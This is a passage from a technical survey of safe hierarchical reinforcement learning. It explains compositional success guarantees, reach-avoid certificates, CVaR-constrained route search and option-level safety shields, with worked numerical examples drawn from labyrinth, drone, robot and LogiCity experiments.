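with $x \ge 0$ and every $p_c$ between 0 and 1. The arrow under each sum means that option $c'$, started in $s'$, leads to the state named. The first constraint balances the books: the agent leaves each state as often as it arrives there, plus once if it begins there. The second requires it to reach the goal with probability at least $1-\delta$. The solution also contains the high-level policy, which chooses $c$ in state $s$ with probability proportional to $x(s,c)$.

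The program is *bilinear* because it multiplies two sets of unknowns, $x$ and $p$. This makes it harder to solve than an ordinary linear program, but the model is small enough for a commercial solver to find the best solution.

Minimising the sum of the $p_c$ favours routes with few options, since options off the route can have a requirement of zero. For a target of 0.95, four options in a row need 0.987 each, for a sum of 3.95, while five need 0.990 each, for a sum of 4.95. The program doesn't yet include any information about which rooms are dangerous.

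### Training, measuring and revising

That information comes from training. The algorithm, called iterative compositional reinforcement learning, repeats these steps:

1. Solve the program to get a route and a requirement for each option.
2. Choose the option whose measured success rate is furthest below its requirement, and train it for 50,000 steps from starting states drawn evenly from its entry set.
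3. Run the option 300 times from sampled entry states and record its success rate.
4. Add the result to the program. An option's requirement may not fall below the rate it has already achieved. Once the option has used up its training budget of 500,000 steps, its requirement may not rise above that rate either.
5. Find the high-level policy with the best predicted success at the measured rates, and stop if the prediction meets the target.

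After the first round, the program minimises the total gap between requirements and measured rates. The algorithm also stops if the program has no solution. Because every budget is finite, the algorithm must eventually stop in one of these two ways. If it stops without a solution, the designer can accept a lower target, allow more training or split the task into smaller pieces.

### The labyrinth

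The grid version of the labyrinth has 1,600 states, one for each position and orientation of the agent, and 12 options. The agent can turn left, turn right or move forward, and each action has a 10% chance of having the effect of a different action. The shortest route runs straight down through the lava rooms and uses options 0, 4, 5 and 9. The table shows what the program required before and after the algorithm abandoned that route.

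| Option | Requirement at 600,000 steps | Requirement at 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 4 (upper lava room) | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 5 and 9 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1, 3, 8 and 10 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| 11 | 0.57 | 0.99 |

At 600,000 steps, options 5 and 9 almost never failed in the program's solution, so options 0 and 4 shared the permitted risk. Splitting that risk evenly would give each a success probability of $\sqrt{0.95}$, which is consistent with the 0.97 in the table.

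Option 4 never got there. After 800,000 training steps in total, it had exhausted its own budget of 500,000 and its measured success rate was 0.88. The lava route could then do no better than 0.88, even if the other three options were perfect. The program switched to a longer route that avoids the lava, using options 1, 3, 8, 10 and 11, and required 0.99 from each. Since $0.99^5$ is about 0.951, this is just enough. All five options met the requirement, and the predicted success of the whole agent rose above 0.95. (The second-column figures for options 0 and 4 place no demand on them, because the new route uses neither.)

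Neary and colleagues attribute option 4's failure to the random slips and say that no amount of training would have fixed it, but their own results give some reason to doubt this. When they repeated the task with an agent that saw only a small image of its surroundings, option 4 reached 0.94. The 2021 paper reports ten runs of the original experiment with different random seeds, and option 4 reached about 0.8 in some and never learned to pass the lava in others. The 0.88 limit therefore seems to reflect one training run rather than the room itself. Failing to learn a subtask within the allotted training is weak evidence that the subtask is impossible. The switch was still right in this case, because the model predicted only 0.91 for the lava route even with option 4 at 0.94. All ten runs met the target within 1.4 million steps.

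An undivided policy, trained with the same algorithm and the same size of network, needed about 30 million steps to meet the target, while the options needed less than two million. In the ball-rolling version, the options needed 450,000 steps, and the undivided policy still failed after more than 13 million. Neary and colleagues point out that the comparison isn't fair, because the options come with entry and exit sets and the undivided policy has to learn without them. The step counts also leave out the runs used to measure success rates. The experiments are better evidence that the method can predict and plan than that it learns 15 or 30 times faster.

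The ball-rolling version also shows why engineers should judge an option by whether it meets its requirement rather than by its training reward. The agent lost reward at every step in proportion to its distance from the exit, which gave it an incentive to end the run early by rolling into the lava. The researchers added a penalty for touching lava to prevent this.

### Where the experiment falls short of the theorem

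The theorem requires a success rate that holds from the worst entry state, but the experiment measured an average over randomly drawn entry states, which can be higher. Suppose each of the five options has two entry states and succeeds with probability 1 from one and 0.98 from the other. Sampling both equally gives an average of 0.99 per option, and the model predicts 0.951 for the route. But if every option starts in its worse state, the route's success rate is $0.98^5$, or 0.904. An option with an average of 0.99 could even fail every time from one entry state, and the whole agent would always fail if the previous option always stopped there.

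Neary and colleagues acknowledge that their figures are only rough estimates of the lower bound, especially for the rolling ball, which has infinitely many entry states. The 2021 paper suggests using Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula that gives a confidence range based on the number of runs. If the runs begin from a mix of starting states, the range is for the average. Engineers would have to run a separate batch from each entry state to get a range for the worst case, which is possible on a grid because the entry sets are finite.

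The number of runs also limits the guarantee. If each of the five options succeeded in exactly 297 of 300 runs, the data would support a success rate of only about 0.845 for the whole route at 95% confidence. The finished options also need a fresh set of runs, because the algorithm retests options between rounds of training and stops as soon as the prediction reaches the target.

In practice, the whole agent's observed success rate stayed close to the model's prediction throughout training. This suggests that success didn't vary much between entry states in these labyrinths, but other tasks may not be as uniform.

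An option has to stop when it reaches its exit set, but the image-based agent may not be able to tell from its camera alone when that happens. Neary and colleagues therefore also assume that some outside mechanism detects it. In an office, this could be a sensor at the lift doors. If the sensor triggers too early, the option ends outside its exit set and the theorem no longer covers what follows.

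### Why the bound is cautious

Other features of the model make its prediction lower than the true figure. Each option has one $p$, set by its hardest entry state, even if the option nearly always starts from an easy one. The model also treats every failure as final.

Suppose "cross the corridor" succeeds on 95% of attempts, hits somebody on 1%, and times out on 4% with the robot still standing safely at the start of the corridor, inside the option's entry set. The model records only the 95% success rate, so it can only bound the chance of a collision at 5%. If the high-level policy may try once more after a timeout, and the same rates apply, the robot gets across with probability $0.95 + 0.04 \times 0.95 = 0.988$, and the chance of a collision is only 1.04%. To use these better figures in the guarantee, engineers need a model that gives an option several possible outcomes, each with its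 own probability and set of end states. They also have to measure each probability from the worst entry state.

Because the prediction is cautious, an engineer who sees 0.94 against a target of 0.95 may spend weeks retraining an option that is already good enough. But a prediction that is too low doesn't put anyone at risk, unlike the error from averaging over entry states.

### Tasks with a required order

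In the labyrinth, the agent only has to reach a goal. Many tasks also require steps in a certain order. The hospital robot, for example, must be cleaned before it enters the ward. Neary and colleagues note that their framework can handle such tasks if the state also records progress through the task. In *Verified Compositions of Neural Network Controllers for Temporal Logic Control Objectives*, Wang, Kalluraya and Kantaros (2022) instead use a program that searches for a sequence of trained controllers and proves that the sequence works.

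The user writes the task in *linear temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about the order of events. The method accepts only tasks that a finite run can complete, so it allows "stay out of the ward until someone has cleaned the robot" but not "never enter the ward". The program translates the task into a finite-state automaton like the one in the Logical Options Framework. Each arrow in the automaton becomes a reach-avoid requirement that the agent stay in states that leave the automaton where it is until it reaches a state that moves the automaton along the arrow.

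For each arrow, the program picks a controller trained for the right region and computes the set of states the system could reach at each step. The arrow passes if these sets stay clear of forbidden regions and one of them lies entirely inside the target. That set becomes the entry set for the next controller. If the arrow doesn't pass, the program tries another controller or backs up and tries another order.

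Wang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated drone with six state variables. In the first task, the drone had to visit two regions in either order while avoiding two obstacles, and the program verified a sequence that takes three steps for each region. In the second, the drone could visit either of two regions. One of the controllers had learned from only 100 examples, compared with 16,000 for each controller in the first task, and the program could not show that it ever reached its region. The program verified the other controller instead. In the third task, the drone had to visit region 1 before region 2, but the controller for region 1 took it through region 2 on the way, so the program found no valid sequence. One may still exist, because the computed sets are larger than the true ones and the search doesn't try every combination.

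In this method, each entry set is the set of states where the last controller could have left the system, so no one has to choose entry sets and composability isn't needed. But a proof covers only one sequence from one set of starting states, and adding an errand in the middle changes every later entry set. Options with fixed entry and exit sets are easier to reuse. When Neary and colleagues built four labyrinths from the same six rooms, they used 150,000 steps to train three options for the first. The second labyrinth needed only one new option, and the fourth needed none.

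Wang and colleagues criticise earlier compositional methods, including that of Neary and colleagues, because a lower bound on the chance of success is often impractical for safety-critical systems and typically applies to a single starting state. The first objection is fair for a target of 0.95, which permits one failure in 20, but the theorem would work just as well with options that fail once in a million runs. The second objection is weaker than it looks, because the model's prediction is the same for every starting state that it merges with the original one, so the theorem covers all of them.

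### When nobody has an exact model

The drone proofs need exact linear equations of motion. *Verified Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Control for Stochastic Systems with Temporal Logic Tasks* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to systems for which engineers have only a simulator and a limit on the size of random disturbances. To find where a robot could be after one step, the program simulates 600,000 sampled states, draws the smallest convex shape around the results and adds a margin of 0.03. This shape contains every reachable state with probability at least 0.9996. The program then samples from this shape and repeats the process.

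In one simulated task, the robot reached its first region in 7 steps and its second in another 26. The guarantee for the whole task is $0.9996^{33}$, or 0.987. This is the chance that all 33 shapes were large enough, not a success rate like those in the labyrinth. If they were all large enough, the robot completes the task on every run in the simulator, as long as the disturbances stay within the limit.

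Using fewer samples makes the calculation faster but requires a wider margin. With the same controllers, but 50,000 samples and a margin of 0.1, the program took 12 seconds instead of 66. However, the larger shapes overlapped the obstacles on the second leg, and the proof failed.

The researchers then ran a 43-step task on a real wheeled robot, with a guarantee of 0.983. The robot succeeded from all 11 starting states tested, although it sometimes strayed slightly outside the computed shapes, probably because of errors in the model and in the robot's position estimate. The starting states covered only a small patch of floor and about one degree of heading. This narrow range helps because the robot switches controllers at a fixed time, after 23 steps, and every possible run must have reached the first region by then. When the researchers put oil on one wheel, the robot left the computed shapes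 and hit an obstacle. The guarantee did not cover this case because the simulator's disturbance limit did not allow for an oily wheel.

### Changing the sets instead of the route

When option 4 fell short, the labyrinth algorithm could only look for another route, because it had to keep the entry and exit sets it was given. Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, describe a method called AutoSpec that changes the sets themselves. It represents a task as a graph in which each node is a region and each edge is a reach-avoid subtask. If the policy for an edge succeeds less often than the user requires, AutoSpec tries up to four repairs, in this order:

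- Shrink the target region to the part that successful runs reached, and mark the places where runs became unsafe as forbidden.
- Add a waypoint between the two regions.
- Remove starting states from which runs failed.
- Add another route to the target through existing regions.

AutoSpec keeps the first repair that brings the success rate above the threshold and then retrains the policies. In an example with nine rooms, the middle region overlapped a trap the agent could not escape. An earlier option could finish its subtask inside the trap, which made it impossible for the next option to succeed. After AutoSpec removed the trap from the region, the agent learned a policy with a higher chance of success.

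Ambadkar and colleagues prove that any run that satisfies the repaired specification also satisfies the original, so a repair never makes the task easier by dropping part of it. They don't guarantee that the agent will succeed. The method estimates success from sampled runs, so it has the same weakness as the labyrinth experiment. A smaller entry set gives the previous option a smaller target, which may lower its success rate. Engineers who trim an entry set therefore have to recheck the previous option.

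### Certificates that survive a local change

A *reach-avoid certificate* closes the gap between the average and the worst entry state. It is a function $C$ that is never negative and meets three conditions for a chosen probability $\rho$:

- $C(s) \le 1$ in every entry state.
- $C(s) \ge 1/(1-\rho)$ in every unsafe state.
- Outside the target, $C$ falls on average by at least some fixed amount at each step, unless it has already reached $1/(1-\rho)$.

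For $\rho = 0.88$, the threshold is 8.33. Because $C$ is non-negative, starts at 1 or less and tends to fall, it climbs to 8.33 with probability at most $1/8.33$, or 0.12. In all other cases the system reaches the target, because $C$ can't keep falling forever. The option therefore succeeds with probability at least 0.88 from every entry state, and engineers can use 0.88 as its $p$ in the high-level model. The certificate sets no deadline, so they have to check the time limit separately. In current methods, a neural network learns $C$, and a program checks the conditions over the whole state space, one small cell at a time.

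Finding a certificate takes a lot of computation, and a change in the building can invalidate it. Lutz, Spaan and Lukina (2025), in *VeRecycle*, show how to recover part of the guarantee when engineers know where something has changed but not how. If $m$ is the lowest value of $C$ anywhere in the changed area, and $m$ is at least 1, the new guarantee is

$$\rho' = \min\left(\rho,\ 1 - \frac{1}{m}\right).$$

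The formula in effect counts any entry into the changed area as a failure. In one example, a robot on a slippery warehouse floor has a certified 0.88 chance of getting safely from room 4 to room 5. Then an obstacle appears in room 2. The robot does not need to enter that room, but it could slide in, so the guarantee falls to 0.70. This calculation took about a thousandth of the computation needed for a new certificate.

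If this option is one of three on a route and the other two have guarantees of 0.95 each, the route's guarantee drops from 0.79 to 0.63. The high-level planner can immediately compare that with a detour, while engineers decide whether a new certificate is worth the effort. The method works only if the change is local. Oil on a wheel alters how the robot moves everywhere, including in the entry states, so no part of the original guarantee would still hold.

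### Combining different kinds of evidence

Engineers will rarely have the same kind of evidence for every option. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes the field as growing rapidly but conceptually fragmented, and classifies methods by whether they are formal or probabilistic, whether they cover one step or many, and how strong a guarantee they give. The high-level model can combine results from different methods, as long as engineers convert each result into a success rate that holds from every entry state.

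| Option | Evidence | $p$ | What the figure depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the corridor | 2,995 test runs without a failure | 0.999 | 95% confidence; success must not vary between entry states |
| Enter the lift | Reach-avoid certificate | 0.99 | A correct model of the robot's motion and its random disturbances |
| Deliver upstairs | Reachability proof | 1 | A correct model, with disturbances inside the assumed limits |

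The product is 0.989, which is valid only if everything in the last column holds. The tested option may be the least reliable even though its $p$ is higher than the certified option's, because a test averages over its starting states. If engineers have time for only one more check, they should test "cross the corridor" from the states in which the robot actually leaves the lift.

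## Giving the high-level policy its own safety limits

The theorem of Neary and colleagues holds for any high-level policy, including a learned one, but it needs a fixed list of options whose entry and exit sets fit together. Goal-conditioned agents and most agents that learn their options along with the whole task have no such list. Without it, engineers have no small model in which to compute a safe plan. If the high-level policy learns only from reward, it will send the robot through a crowd whenever the crowd is on the shortest route.

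Engineers can still limit such a policy if they can estimate how much harm each choice is likely to cause. They can use these estimates to reject routes before the robot leaves, to train the policy to pick better subgoals, or to make the policy less likely to pick dangerous options when it runs. The estimates come from experience, so none of these limits is as strong as a proof.

### Searching for a route within a cost limit

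Lu and colleagues replace the learned high-level policy with a search that places waypoints. In their method, CoSHRL, a low-level policy learns to travel between pairs of nearby points chosen at random. It loses 1 unit of reward per step, so it learns the shortest route. It also learns a probability distribution for the cost of each trip but ignores this cost when choosing actions. If two waypoints lie on opposite sides of a crowd, the robot drives straight through it. Only the search can prevent this, by placing waypoints around the crowd.

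The search is a variant of RRT\*, a standard path-planning algorithm that grows a tree of waypoints from the starting point. Each round has three steps:

1. Pick a random new point close to the tree.
2. Connect it to whichever nearby waypoint gives the shortest total route, leaving out any connection that would break the cost limit.
3. Reroute neighbouring waypoints through the new point if that shortens their routes and keeps them within the limit.

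If $C_i$ is the cost of the $i$-th leg, a route with $m$ legs must satisfy

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C_1 + C_2 + \dots + C_m) \le K,$$

where CVaR is the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs, as before. The program finds the distribution of the total by *convolution*. For each possible total, it adds up the probabilities of all the combinations of leg costs that produce it.

Suppose a route has two legs, and on each leg the robot spends 10 seconds close to people on 10% of trips and no time otherwise. Convolving the two distributions gives a total of 0 seconds with probability 81%, 10 seconds with probability 18% and 20 seconds with probability 1%. For $\alpha = 0.1$, the worst tenth of trips consists of the 1% of all trips that total 20 seconds and another 9% that total 10, so the CVaR is 11 seconds and the route passes if the limit is 15.

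This calculation assumes that the legs are independent. If the same crowd fills both corridors, each leg adds 10 seconds on the same trips, and the true CVaR is 20. A more cautious search could add the CVaRs of the separate legs, which also gives 20 here. This sum is never too low if the single-leg figures are right, by the property that Majumdar and Pavone use, but the search would reject some acceptable routes.

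The search applies CVaR to the whole route from the start, so it doesn't have to adjust the risk level after each transition. That adjustment is where the method Godbout and Durand studied went wrong. Lu and colleagues also prove that the search converges to the shortest route within the limit as the number of sampled points grows, and that any route it returns earlier is also within the limit. Both results assume that the low-level estimates are correct.

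The main practical advantage is that $K$ and $\alpha$ appear only in the search, so a new limit requires only a new search. A hospital could set a stricter limit during visiting hours and use the same trained networks. In the examples on the project page by Lu and colleagues, the routes go further into the dangerous area as the limit rises.

Lu and colleagues tested CoSHRL in a simulated maze with two hazardous areas, where each step inside a hazard incurred a cost of 1. With cost limits of 4, 7 and 10, the agent reached its goal on nearly every run and exceeded the limit on 4%, 6% and 6% of runs, respectively. Two non-hierarchical methods with cost constraints almost never reached the goal. In a second test, each step in a hazard incurred a random cost of 0, 1 or 2, and the limit $K$ was always 10. The table gives averages over 100 runs and includes SORB, an unconstrained planner, for comparison.

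| Planner | CVaR at the chosen $\alpha$ | Runs costing more than 10 | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoSHRL, $\alpha = 0.9$ | 8.47 | 16% | 47.8 |
| CoSHRL, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 9.20 | 11% | 48.6 |
| CoSHRL, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 12.11 | 7% | 48.6 |
| SORB | 15.14 (at $\alpha = 0.1$) | 30.5% | 53.0 |

The strictest setting exceeded its limit by about a fifth. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the network's representation of costs as a short list of possible values with the extremes cut off. Those extremes matter most when $\alpha$ is small. The measurement is also rough, because the worst tenth of 100 runs is only ten runs. Even so, the strictest setting broke the limit least often, and its paths were less than 2% longer than those for $\alpha = 0.9$. Engineers who need a CVaR of 10 could therefore set the search's limit to 8 and measure the resulting CVaR.

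The method also worked in a maze where the agent saw only first-person images. With limits of 0, 4 and 8, the agent exceeded the limit on 2%, 4% and 5% of runs, respectively. In all these tests, CoSHRL relies on a low-level policy that nearly always reaches the next waypoint. If the agent gets stuck on the way, it may be in a place the search never evaluated.

### Counting the cost so far

CoSHRL settles the route before the robot leaves. A learned high-level policy makes a new choice after each leg, so it needs a form of the cost limit that it can apply in every state. Pankayaraj and Varakantham (2023), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Hard Exploration Problems*, use the condition

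$$B(s) + F(s) - L(s) \le C.$$

$F(s)$ is the expected cost from state $s$ to the end of the run. $B(s)$ is the *backward cost value*, the average cost the agent has built up by the time it is in $s$. Both include $L(s)$, the expected cost of the current leg, so the formula subtracts it once. Suppose the delivery robot may spend 30 seconds per round close to people. At the lift doors, $B$ is 18 seconds, $F$ is 17 and $L$ is 5. The total is $18 + 17 - 5 = 30$ seconds, so the choice is just within the limit.

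Pankayaraj and Varakantham prove that a two-level agent can learn $B$ from ordinary runs, assuming every low-level episode eventually ends. The low-level policy has no limit of its own. It earns a reward for reaching its subgoal, minus a weighted cost. A more common reward, based on distance to the subgoal, could encourage the policy to stop short when reaching the subgoal would incur a high cost.

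In a four-room grid with pits, the method was the only one tested that met the cost limit, and it earned as much reward as an unconstrained hierarchical agent. In another grid, two non-hierarchical methods also met the limit but earned much less reward.

$B$ is only an average, so a robot that has already spent 28 seconds close to people on this round gets the same value of 18 at the lift doors as one that has spent 8. If the limit has to hold on every round, the state must include the actual running total, as in the budget methods described earlier.

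### Learning to choose safe subgoals

*Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* trains both levels for safety. In its method, ITES, a high-level policy picks a new subgoal every 10 or 20 steps. A separate network, the *cost model* $C_M(g,s)$, estimates the probability that subgoal $g$ is safe, given what the agent observes in state $s$. This network learns from states the agent has visited, with safe and unsafe examples balanced because unsafe ones would otherwise be too rare.

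The cost model begins with 30,000 steps of random exploration. After those steps in one maze, it could identify only 20–30% of the hazardous states, and it needed about 500,000 steps to become reliable. Early in training, the high-level policy therefore gets no warning about most hazardous states.

With the cost model alone, the high-level policy chose the safe but impractical subgoals described earlier. ITES therefore adds a high-level cost critic $Q_c(s,g)$, which estimates the cost from now until the end of the episode if the agent chooses $g$. The high-level policy learns to minimise

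$$-Q(s,g) + \beta_a L_{\text{adj}}(s,g) - \beta_s C_M(g,s) + \lambda Q_c(s,g),$$

where $Q$ is the expected reward and $L_{\text{adj}}$ penalises subgoals that are too far away. The weights $\beta_a$ and $\beta_s$ are fixed. The multiplier $\lambda$ adjusts itself as in the training of a single option, by comparing $Q_c$ with the cost limit $d$.

For example, suppose two subgoals have the same expected reward and distance penalty. One is in the open corridor, with a safety estimate of 0.95 and an expected cost of 3. The other is behind a wall, with a safety estimate of 0.99 and an expected cost of 12. Lower scores are better. With $\beta_s = 10$ and no cost critic, the scores are −9.5 and −9.9, so the policy selects the subgoal behind the wall. With the critic and $\lambda = 1$, the scores are −6.5 and 2.1, so it selects the one in the corridor.

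The critic has two gaps. It compares the limit only with future cost, so a robot that has used 20 of its 25 units can still choose a subgoal predicted to use 20 more. It also doesn't measure whether the robot can reach the subgoal. If the robot waits harmlessly in front of a wall it can't get past, the cost may be zero.

#### When the low level cannot reach the subgoal

*Strict Subgoal Execution* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) discourages the high-level policy from choosing subgoals that the low level can't reach. Many hierarchical methods treat a failed attempt as a success at reaching wherever the agent ended up. This helps the low level learn, but it also teaches the high level to keep choosing subgoals that don't work. *Strict Subgoal Execution* instead records each failure as the end of the episode, with zero return, so the high-level policy loses all the reward it might have collected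 afterwards. It separately gives credit for the last waypoint the agent reached. Its route planner also penalizes any connection on which the low level often fails.

A policy trained this way may avoid whole areas where it has failed before, so Hwang and colleagues add a second high-level policy to explore neglected areas. Their method has no safety constraint, so engineers would have to add something like a cost critic.

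The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a high-level policy can learn to compensate for an unreliable low level in strange ways that hide low-level bugs. For example, if "enter the lift" often fails when the robot approaches from the left, the high-level policy might learn to send the robot to an otherwise pointless spot on the right first. Deliveries would then succeed, and engineers would miss the fault unless they recorded each subgoal's success rate separately, broken down by direction of approach.

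#### Staying safe on the way

The low level of ITES uses a world model, a set of eight networks that predict the next state from the current state and action. During training, the program picks a random number of steps $n$, simulates the policy for $n$ steps and applies the cost model to the final state. Over many updates, this optimises the average safety of the simulated path. Adding up the cost at every simulated step instead made training less stable.

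However, an average can hide a brief danger. With a new subgoal every 20 steps, $n$ ranges from 1 to 19, so a collision that is sure to happen at one of those steps lowers the average safety by only about 5%.

*Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* reports results on three long tasks: a four-legged robot walking through a C-shaped maze, a four-legged robot walking through a W-shaped maze, and an arm pushing an object. The table compares ITES, over five random seeds, with non-hierarchical methods that also kept their average cost within the limit.

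| Task | Cost limit | ITES cost | ITES success | Best success among the other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-shaped maze | 25 | 15.2 | 88% | 0% |
| W-shaped maze | 200 | 183 | 35% | 5% |
| Pushing an object | 25 | 12.8 | 42% | 0% |

In the C-shaped maze, the other methods kept their costs down mainly by standing still, so a fairer comparison is with a hierarchical agent that has a Lagrange multiplier on its high-level policy. ITES had a similar success rate to that agent, with 42% less cost.

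A robot can stay within its cost limit and still spend a lot of time in danger. In the mazes, each step close to a wall costs 1 and a run lasts at most 500 steps, so a limit of 200 allows the robot to spend 40% of a full-length run close to a wall. In the C-shaped maze, the average cost is 15.2, with a reported spread of 17.3. If this spread is a standard deviation, some results must have been above 25, because costs can't be negative and values between 0 and 25 with an average of 15.2 can't vary that much.

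Removing the high-level safety terms from ITES raised safety costs, and removing the low-level term made them vary more. A non-hierarchical agent with the same kind of simulated check did much worse on a short navigation task. It could look only 10 steps ahead because the world model's predictions became unreliable over longer periods. ITES could place a subgoal at that distance and use the high-level critic to account for what came later.

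In the maze tasks, the robot senses its own position and joints but not the walls. Its cost model therefore has to learn where the danger is in that particular maze, and would have to be retrained for a new layout. A designer must also choose which parts of the state make up a subgoal.

### Making dangerous options less likely

A policy trained with ITES may still choose a dangerous subgoal, because nothing intervenes when it makes the choice, as a shield would. The option shield of Ascari and colleagues builds on the single-action shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023). Engineers write the safety rules as a short logic program, which combines them with uncertain sensor readings. In one example, a car's sensors give an 80% chance of an obstacle ahead, and accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash 90% of the time, so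 accelerating is safe with probability $1 - 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.28$.

Looking further ahead in the same way would require a model of how the environment changes, as well as much more computation. Ascari and colleagues instead learn the safety of a whole option from experience. Let $q(s,a)$ be the probability that action $a$ is safe in state $s$, according to the logic program, and let $P_o(s)$ be the probability that option $o$ stays safe from $s$ until it stops. Then

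$$P_o(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[q(s,a)\left(\beta_o(s') + (1-\beta_o(s'))\,P_o(s')\right)\right],$$

where the expectation is over the option's next action $a$ and the resulting state $s'$. With probability $\beta_o(s')$, the option stops in $s'$ and no further danger counts. Otherwise, it has to stay safe from $s'$ onwards as well.

The unknown $P_o$ appears on both sides of the formula, so the program starts with a guess for every state and applies the formula repeatedly. Suppose an option always takes three steps, which are safe with probabilities 0.99, 0.95 and 0.99, and every guess starts at 0.5.

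| Rounds | Before step 1 | Before step 2 | Before step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.495 | 0.475 | 0.990 |
| 2 | 0.470 | 0.941 | 0.990 |
| 3 | 0.931 | 0.941 | 0.990 |

After three rounds, the values are correct and stop changing. Ascari and colleagues prove that this always happens if an option is certain to stop within $N$ steps. The formula then has exactly one solution, or *fixed point*, and the program reaches it in at most $N$ rounds from any initial guesses between 0 and 1. This is because after $k$ rounds, the guesses affect only runs that last more than $k$ steps.

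The theorem doesn't cover an option that stops with constant probability 1/50 at each step, because such an option has no maximum duration. The same argument still shows that the influence of the initial guesses shrinks toward zero and is at most 13% after 100 rounds.

Applying the formula exactly requires the environment's transition probabilities. The agent can instead learn from each step it takes. After moving from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ while option $o$ is running, it computes a target

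$$y_t = q(s_t,a_t)\left[\beta_o(s_{t+1}) + (1-\beta_o(s_{t+1}))\,\hat{P}_o(s_{t+1})\right]$$

and moves its estimate towards it:

$$\hat{P}_o(s_t) \leftarrow \hat{P}_o(s_t) + \eta\left[y_t - \hat{P}_o(s_t)\right].$$

With an estimate of 0.5, a target of 0.94 and a step size $\eta$ of 0.1, the new estimate is 0.544. The learned function $\hat{P}_o$ is a *safety critic*. Because an option's safety doesn't depend on the high-level policy, engineers can train the critic in advance on data from any high-level policy, or online while the policy learns.

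The shield then changes the high-level policy's probabilities $\Pi(o \mid s)$ to

$$\Pi^+(o \mid s) = \frac{\hat{P}_o(s)\,\Pi(o \mid s)}{\sum_{o'} \hat{P}_{o'}(s)\,\Pi(o' \mid s)}.$$

#### The LogiCity experiments

Ascari and colleagues tested the shield in LogiCity, a simulated city on a grid. The agent has four options, each of which takes it to the next junction in one direction. During school time, pedestrians block the shortest route to the goal. The large map also has a military zone that the agent must never enter. On the smaller "stochastic" map, the agent has a 30% chance at each step of repeating its previous action, so it may fail to brake or turn in time. A violation ends the episode. Each method trained for 500,000 steps with each of ten random seeds.

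| Map | Compared with | Reduction, critic learned online | Reduction, pretrained critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Options with a Lagrange multiplier | 83% | Almost no violations left |
| Stochastic | Options with a Lagrange multiplier | 80% | 99% |
| Stochastic | Step-by-step shield | 75% | 98% |

The agents with option shields also learned to reach the goal efficiently. On the large map, the agents with the step-by-step shield had few violations but never learned to reach the goal, so a comparison there would not be meaningful.

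These figures count violations during training, and many can remain even after an 83% reduction. In the tuning runs on the large map, the chosen Lagrangian setting led to an average of 773 violations, so a reduction that size would leave about 130. The pretrained critic does much better, but it needs a separate data collection phase in which the agent may have to break the rules to learn which options are dangerous, so it suits a simulator but not a hospital.

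For the Lagrangian baseline, Ascari and colleagues chose the setting with the fewest violations among those that solved the task. Other settings reduced violations to about 206, but the agent no longer reached the goal. None of the six fixed penalty sizes tried on the large map produced an agent that reached the goal.

#### What the shield lets through

Because the shield only reweights options, it offers little protection when every option is bad. Suppose the high-level policy is equally likely to choose two options, one with a safety of 0.2 and the other with 0.1. The shield changes their probabilities to 2/3 and 1/3. The chance of staying safe is then

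$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.2 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.1 = 0.167,$$

which leaves an 83% chance of a violation, compared with 85% without the shield.

If the safety values have mean $m$ and variance $v$ under the original policy, the shield raises the chance of staying safe from $m$ to $m + v/m$. A variance can't be negative, so the shield never lowers that chance if its estimates are right. Yang and colleagues prove the same for single actions. But if all the options are equally dangerous, the variance is zero and the shield changes nothing.

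A safe alternative doesn't help much either if the policy strongly prefers the dangerous option. Suppose the policy chooses an option with a 0.5 probability of being safe 99% of the time, and one with a 0.999 probability the rest of the time. After reweighting, it still chooses the dangerous option 98% of the time, and the chance of a violation is 49%. Yang and colleagues warn that training may even encourage unsafe but rewarding actions. They add a penalty of $-\log P(\text{safe})$ to the training objective, where $P(\text{safe})$ is the chance that the shielded policy acts safely. An engineer could add the same penalty to an option shield.

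A stricter shield would remove every option with a safety below some minimum, say 0.999, and make the robot stop and wait if none is left. The critic may not be accurate enough for this. It is trained to minimise squared error, and mistaking 0.99 for 0.999 adds only about 0.00008 to that error, so training does little to correct the mistake. Yet an option with a safety of 0.99 fails ten times as often as one with a safety of 0.999. Engineers who want a hard minimum should test each option as described earlier and not rely on the critic alone.

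The score also ignores whatever happens after the option stops. Suppose "cross the corridor" is perfectly safe but ends in a place where only the options with safeties of 0.2 and 0.1 are available. The critic gives it a score of 1, so the shield does not discourage it. Even though the shield is working as designed, the robot then has an 83% chance of a violation on its next choice.

Engineers can make the score account for what happens after the option stops by replacing $\beta_o(s')$ in the recursion with $\beta_o(s')\,W(s')$, where $W(s')$ is the chance of staying safe after stopping in $s'$. In this example, $W$ would be 0.167, so the option would score 0.167 instead of 1. But $W$ depends on what the high-level policy does next, so engineers would have to keep updating the critic as that policy learns, and data from other policies would no longer be enough.

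A critic can also predict safety over a fixed number of steps, regardless of where an option ends. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) does this for single actions and changes each unsafe action as little as possible. A critic that predicts 60 steps ahead would cover a 40-step crossing and the 20 steps after it, but it would miss a trap that becomes dangerous only at step 70.

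The score also favours short options. If each step is 99.9% safe, a 10-step option scores 0.990 and the 40-step crossing in the earlier example scores 0.961. Four 10-step options in a row carry the same risk as the crossing, but the shield compares only single choices, so it tends to favour the shorter option.

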